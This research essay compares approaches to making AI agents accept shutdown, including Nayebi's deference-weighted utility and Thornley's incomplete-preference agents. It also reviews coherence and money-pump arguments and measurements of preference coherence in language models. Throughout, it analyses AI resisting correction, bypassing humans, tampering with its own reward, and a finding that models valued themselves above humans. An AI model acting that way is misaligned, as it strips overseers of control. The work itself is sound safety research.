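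The ranking works because each part is bounded. If the task could be worth 1,000 instead of 10, the same weights would let it outweigh deference. With truly ranked utilities, no amount of task success could make up for any loss of deference. Benavoli and colleagues call such utilities non-Archimedean and argue that safe AI needs both them and incomplete preferences. Nayebi's weights achieve the same result with an ordinary utility function, as long as the bounds hold.

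Learned utilities and imperfect planning reduce the safety margin. Nayebi bounds the chance of a failure in a single round by C × ε, where ε combines the planning error with four times the largest error in the learned utility. With the weights above, C is 32. An ε of 0.001 limits the chance of failure to 3.2%, but when ε is above about 0.03, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Cutting the task's weight to 0.001 lowers C to about 9.4, but the best and worst results on the task then differ in value by only 0.02, so small errors elsewhere could easily hide the difference.

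Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent learns each of the five parts to within a mean squared error of ε, and its plans are within ε of the best, then the chance that it violates any of the safety properties stays below a bound. Within that bound, people still benefit on average, provided they are vigilant enough to switch the agent off when its plan looks worse than stopping. A low average error is reassuring only if the average covers the situations the agent will actually bring about, and Nayebi accepts that collecting good enough data is the main remaining problem. The guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that an attacker has modified. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate these properties, although it is possible to check a limited number of steps.

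Nayebi motivates the design by proving that no single reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can gain a lot by tampering with its own reward, and it is also rewarded for entering states that people consider catastrophic. But the weighted sum also assigns a single number to each history, so the proof is a stronger argument against scoring only the task than against maximising expected utility.

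The agent now values some of its own actions. It gets utility from the act of waiting, so it isn't indifferent to button manipulation and doesn't meet the premises of Thornley's First Theorem. The drawback is that it always defers, even to a toddler in a self-driving car.

Thornley's proposal changes the form of the agent's preferences so that their content matters less, whereas Nayebi's relies on their content. If training gave a POST-agent a terrible goal, such as making paperclips, but made it fully neutral, the agent would pursue that goal until someone pressed the shutdown button and then, in most cases, stop. Nayebi's agent has to learn what counts as deferring, telling the truth and being careful. If it wrongly learned that some way of bypassing the human counts as waiting, the large weight on deference would give it no reason to avoid bypassing the human in that way.

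## Whether competent agents must become utility maximisers

Thornley's proposal depends on an agent keeping preferences that no utility function can represent. If training or self-improvement tended to remove such preferences, the proposal could fail just as agents became capable enough to be dangerous. Results that depend on assuming a utility maximiser would then apply to advanced systems in general.

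Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that we should expect competent agents to become something like utility maximisers. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility will sometimes leave itself worse off by its own standards, and that strong and general optimisation tends to remove such behaviour. The optimisation could come from training, from programmers who dislike the waste, or from the agent changing itself. This can happen even if the agent doesn't value rationality, as long as someone notices the loss.

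### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent will pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 for one from San Francisco to San Jose, and $50 for one from San Jose to Berkeley. After three rides it is back in Berkeley with $150 less. No utility function fits these preferences, because Berkeley would need a higher utility than itself. Philosophers call a series of offers like this a money pump.

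An agent that sees all three offers coming can avoid the loss. It knows it would pay to leave San Jose for Berkeley, so it treats the ride to San Jose as a ride back to Berkeley, and it stops in San Francisco. But a different series of offers catches this agent too:

1. It can pay $50 to stay in Berkeley, or go on to the next choice.
2. It can have San Jose for free, or go on again.
3. It can have San Francisco or Berkeley for free.

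At the last choice, the agent would pick San Francisco over Berkeley. Knowing this, it would pick San Jose at the second choice, since it prefers San Jose to San Francisco. Knowing that, it pays $50 at the start to stay in Berkeley, which it could have had for nothing.

Arbital also describes a money pump for people who choose as Allais's subjects did. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, the player wins $1 million on 90–99. If it is set to B, the player wins $5 million on 91–99. The player prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch from A to B before the dice are rolled. If the first die shows a 9, A now guarantees $1 million, while B has a 10% chance of paying nothing, so the player pays another penny to switch back. If the first die shows anything else, the player wins nothing under either setting. In every case, the player would have been a cent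 or two better off leaving the switch alone.

This pump doesn't work on an agent that can commit to a plan. Such an agent pays one cent for B and leaves the switch there, so it gets what it wanted at the start. An agent that can't commit, but predicts its own choices, knows that it would switch back. It would pay an extra cent for a lock that holds the switch at B, spending two cents on something available for one. The case for averaging by probability is therefore weaker for agents that can commit.

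### A pump for incomplete preferences

Now suppose an agent has incomplete preferences over three things:

- A is a Fabergé egg and a dollar.
- A− is the egg alone.
- B is a long-lost wedding album.

The agent prefers A to A−, which is A minus a dollar, but has no preference between B and either of them. It holds A, and a trader announces two offers, first to swap A for B and then B for A−. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it decides each swap by tossing a coin, it has a one in four chance of finishing with A−, a dollar worse off than when it started.

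Unlike the taxi passenger, whose preferences required every payment, the agent isn't forced by its preferences to lose the dollar. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that it can therefore protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent swaps A for B, it has turned down A, so under this rule it must refuse A−. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

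Thornley also shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between C and D. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if it prefers A to C and C to D, because the rule would then exclude C and leave it with D. But by transitivity it also prefers A to D, so both options are worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

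### What the theorems establish

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) presents money pumps as examples of a large family of "coherence theorems". People often say these prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems people usually cite and found none that proves this.

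The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from the four axioms without referring to losses, and Savage's theorem has the same form. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, from bets that an agent accepts because its beliefs break the rules of probability, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it establishes that a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that give every possibility a non-zero chance. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

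Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each of the four axioms separately, but its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. A simple money pump for cyclic preferences doesn't need completeness, but it rules out only cycles. The preferences over the egg and the album contain no cycle, yet no utility function fits them.

A commenter on Thornley's article objected that every theorem has assumptions, so a theorem that assumes completeness can still be a coherence theorem. The disagreement is mostly about the term "coherence theorem", since both sides accept that completeness needs a separate argument. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the disputed claim more precise and proves that it is false in general.

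Yudkowsky's argument therefore lacks the theorem it seemed to rest on, but it still has some support. Agents might still be better off with complete preferences, in which case training could favour such preferences.

### Would an agent gain by filling the gaps?

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. Their example treats two people, John and David, as a single agent choosing a pizza. The agent accepts a swap only if both of them prefer it. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John values them at 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so the agent has no preference between anchovy and the other two. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy therefore correspond to A, A− and B.

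Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and gets one offer. If it has mushroom, it can swap it for anchovy, and if it has anchovy, it can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. The table gives the expected utility of each plan:

| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 |
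| Accept only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |

Both gain 0.5 if they agree in advance to give up their vetoes. Without the vetoes, the agent ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are complete.

If the agent were three times as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David would lose from this deal, because the swap he dislikes would come up more often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, both parties to the contract gain 0.25. The agent ends up with anchovy as often as before, but some of its mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni.

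Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge two gaps in the argument. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely to come, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest fixes for both but don't work out the details.

Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that incomplete preferences don't lead to dominated strategies if the agent chooses well. Petersen proposes that the agent compare whole plans, discard any that it likes less than another available plan, and pick any of the rest, rather than refuse every swap it has no positive reason to accept. In the pizza example, this excludes only the plan of refusing both swaps, so the agent avoids the loss without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom. Petersen proves that agents following a rule of this kind avoid both the losses that their preferences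 would otherwise force on them and those that their preferences would merely permit. The proofs cover agents that predict their own later choices, including in uncertain environments, as long as their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

Another worry is that an agent following Petersen's rule would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off arbitrarily towards one of them. We can predict where the mule will end up from the way it is walking, but this doesn't mean it preferred that option all along. Petersen also proves that if an agent later meets options it had never considered, some gaps in its preferences always remain, however many choices it faces.

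A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal just moves the completion of preferences to the first step. The pizza table partly supports this objection. Each of the three remaining plans is best under some fixed weighting of the two people's utilities. Accepting both swaps is best if David's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, accepting only the anchovy if it is higher, and accepting only the pepperoni if it is lower. So once the agent has picked a plan, a single utility function fits everything it does in this problem. The agent could use a different weighting in the next problem, but not if it planned for both problems together from the start.

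Picking among the three plans with equal probability is also worse for both David and John than always accepting both swaps. It averages 2.33 for David and 1.83 for John, while always accepting gives them 2.5 and 2. Training that rewarded either person's utility would favour always accepting over picking at random.

These points apply to agents whose preferences come from a set of utility functions. Thornley's neutral agents also give up independence, so their behaviour need not fit any such weighting. To apply to them, Wentworth and Lorell's argument would have to show that having no preference between short and long runs makes an agent lose something it cares about. Suppose the agent could swap a short run with two coins for a long run, and then swap the long run for a short run with three coins. An agent that refused both swaps would miss out on a coin, but one that compared whole plans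 would make both swaps without needing a preference about when it shuts down.

### How strong the pressure is

Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his model of power, but he is sceptical that optimisation would produce agents that maximise expected utility, and refers readers to criticism by Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales. Bales grants that heavy optimisation will probably make AI harder to exploit, but doubts that it will remove every exploitable preference, because the benefits of doing so are smaller and the drawbacks larger than they first appear.

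Being immune to money pumps is useful only if somebody is likely to try one. That person has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. They could also lie to the agent, threaten it, or use better information against it, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the agent from any of these.

Removing exploitable preferences also takes effort that developers could spend on improving the system in other ways. Calculating expected utility exactly is intractable when the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. And an agent with cyclic preferences may not want a successor without them. For example, the taxi passenger prefers San Francisco to Berkeley. A successor that consistently ranked Berkeley first, San Jose second and San Francisco third would pay to go from San Francisco to Berkeley, and the original agent would see this as paying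 to go somewhere worse.

Bales points out that successful organisations can have exploitable preferences. Suppose the three members of a company's board rank three plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences, where a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z and a majority prefers Z to X. Many companies still make decisions by majority vote despite fierce competition, so either these cycles do little harm in practice or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

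Continuity differs from the other axioms because violating it doesn't lead to a guaranteed loss. An agent that refuses any risk of some disaster will pay a penny to avoid a one in a billion chance of it, just as it would to avoid a 10% chance. The agent gets the reduction in risk it paid for, even if that may look like a bad use of a penny.

Bales's point about exploiters doesn't cover every kind of loss, because inconsistent choices can waste resources even when nobody takes advantage of them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. An administrator who spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, could have saved more people with the same budget. A process that selects for results will tend to remove this kind of waste.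 But the administrator already has a goal that ranks every outcome by the number of lives saved, so while the example shows why an agent with such a goal should put a consistent price on a life, it doesn't show why an agent should have such a goal.

AI Impacts concludes that coherence arguments imply some pressure towards coherence, but do not imply that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms. It says the pressure could come from an agent's incentive to reform its own preferences, from designers' incentives to make agents more coherent, or from selection processes that have the same effect.

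Yudkowsky's own conclusion is also more limited than the claim that capable agents maximise utility. On Arbital, he accepts that no real agent can be perfectly coherent, and predicts only that humans won't be able to foresee any specific, significant violation. He allows for violations that do the agent no harm, and for powerful systems that can't modify themselves or build other agents. He also warns against a safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent. If their coherence isn't almost certain, he considers it possible, though difficult, to make an agent incoherent deliberately for safety. The designers would have to deal with pressure from the training process and from the agent itself.

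A different argument for expecting AI to resist correction does not rely on money pumps. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that an AI will use the same kind of thinking to get around safeguards. This could be true of an agent with incomplete preferences or an unusual attitude to risk. It would then be a reason to worry about such agents, but not to think that they will become utility maximisers.

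### Measuring coherence in language models

Researchers can also study whether AI systems are becoming more coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, uses utility functions to analyse language models' preferences. It finds that independently sampled preferences from current models are highly coherent, and more so in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models. Some of the values they found were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

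If larger models are more coherent, that is some evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, since nobody had to build a utility function into them. How much it supports the prediction depends on what a good fit can detect. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers need a way to fit utilities to noisy choices. One standard method treats the utility of each option as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

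P(X chosen over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y)/√(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

This method can fit incomplete preferences almost perfectly. Suppose a model nearly always chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, but picks about evenly between the album and either of them. We can give the egg a mean of 0, the egg with a dollar a mean of 0.5, and both a standard deviation of 0.1. If the album has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the egg with a dollar over the egg more than 99.9% of the time, the egg over the album 48% of the time, and the egg with a dollar over the album 52% of the time. The gap in the model's preferences shows up as a large standard deviation for the album, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. Finding such gaps requires slightly improving one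 option and checking directly whether the model's choices change.

A good fit can also depend on the prompts. Models chose differently when Tak and colleagues used a fear prompt, and when Thornley and colleagues changed the order of the options in their early tests. A model could therefore look consistent under one set of prompts and still lack a single fixed goal.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, asks a related question: when a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They divide its average squared error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. Their measure is

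incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance).

For example, suppose two thermostats are each meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. One always keeps it at 22, and the other keeps it at 18 half the time and 22 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several settings the larger models were more incoherent. This is evidence against the idea that scale alone will make models consistently pursue a single goal. However, incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

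These findings are compatible with *Utility Engineering* because the two studies measure different things. A robot that took the same circular taxi ride on every attempt would have an incoherence of 0, despite its cyclic preferences. A model could also have consistent preferences between outcomes described in a sentence and still make erratic mistakes when it tries to bring one about.

Even an excellent fit would not settle whether the results on shutdown and power apply to a model, though it would support treating the model as having utilities over the kinds of outcomes researchers asked about. Researchers can't tell from choices between guaranteed outcomes whether the model averages utilities by probability, because a risk-weighted agent ranks those outcomes the same way. Utility indifference also needs more than an approximate fit, because even small errors in its correction term matter.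 And a model's answers to questions may not match what it would do during a long task.

A better test would be to estimate a model's utilities from one set of choices and use them to predict its behaviour in a different setting, as Brown and Young did with agents in mazes. For shutdown, researchers could check whether a model's stated preferences predict how much it will give up to stay on.

Whether training pushes an agent toward or away from utility maximisation may also depend on what the training rewards. In Thornley and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary reward made Qwen3-14B less neutral about shutdown, much as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but rewarding varied choices made it more neutral.
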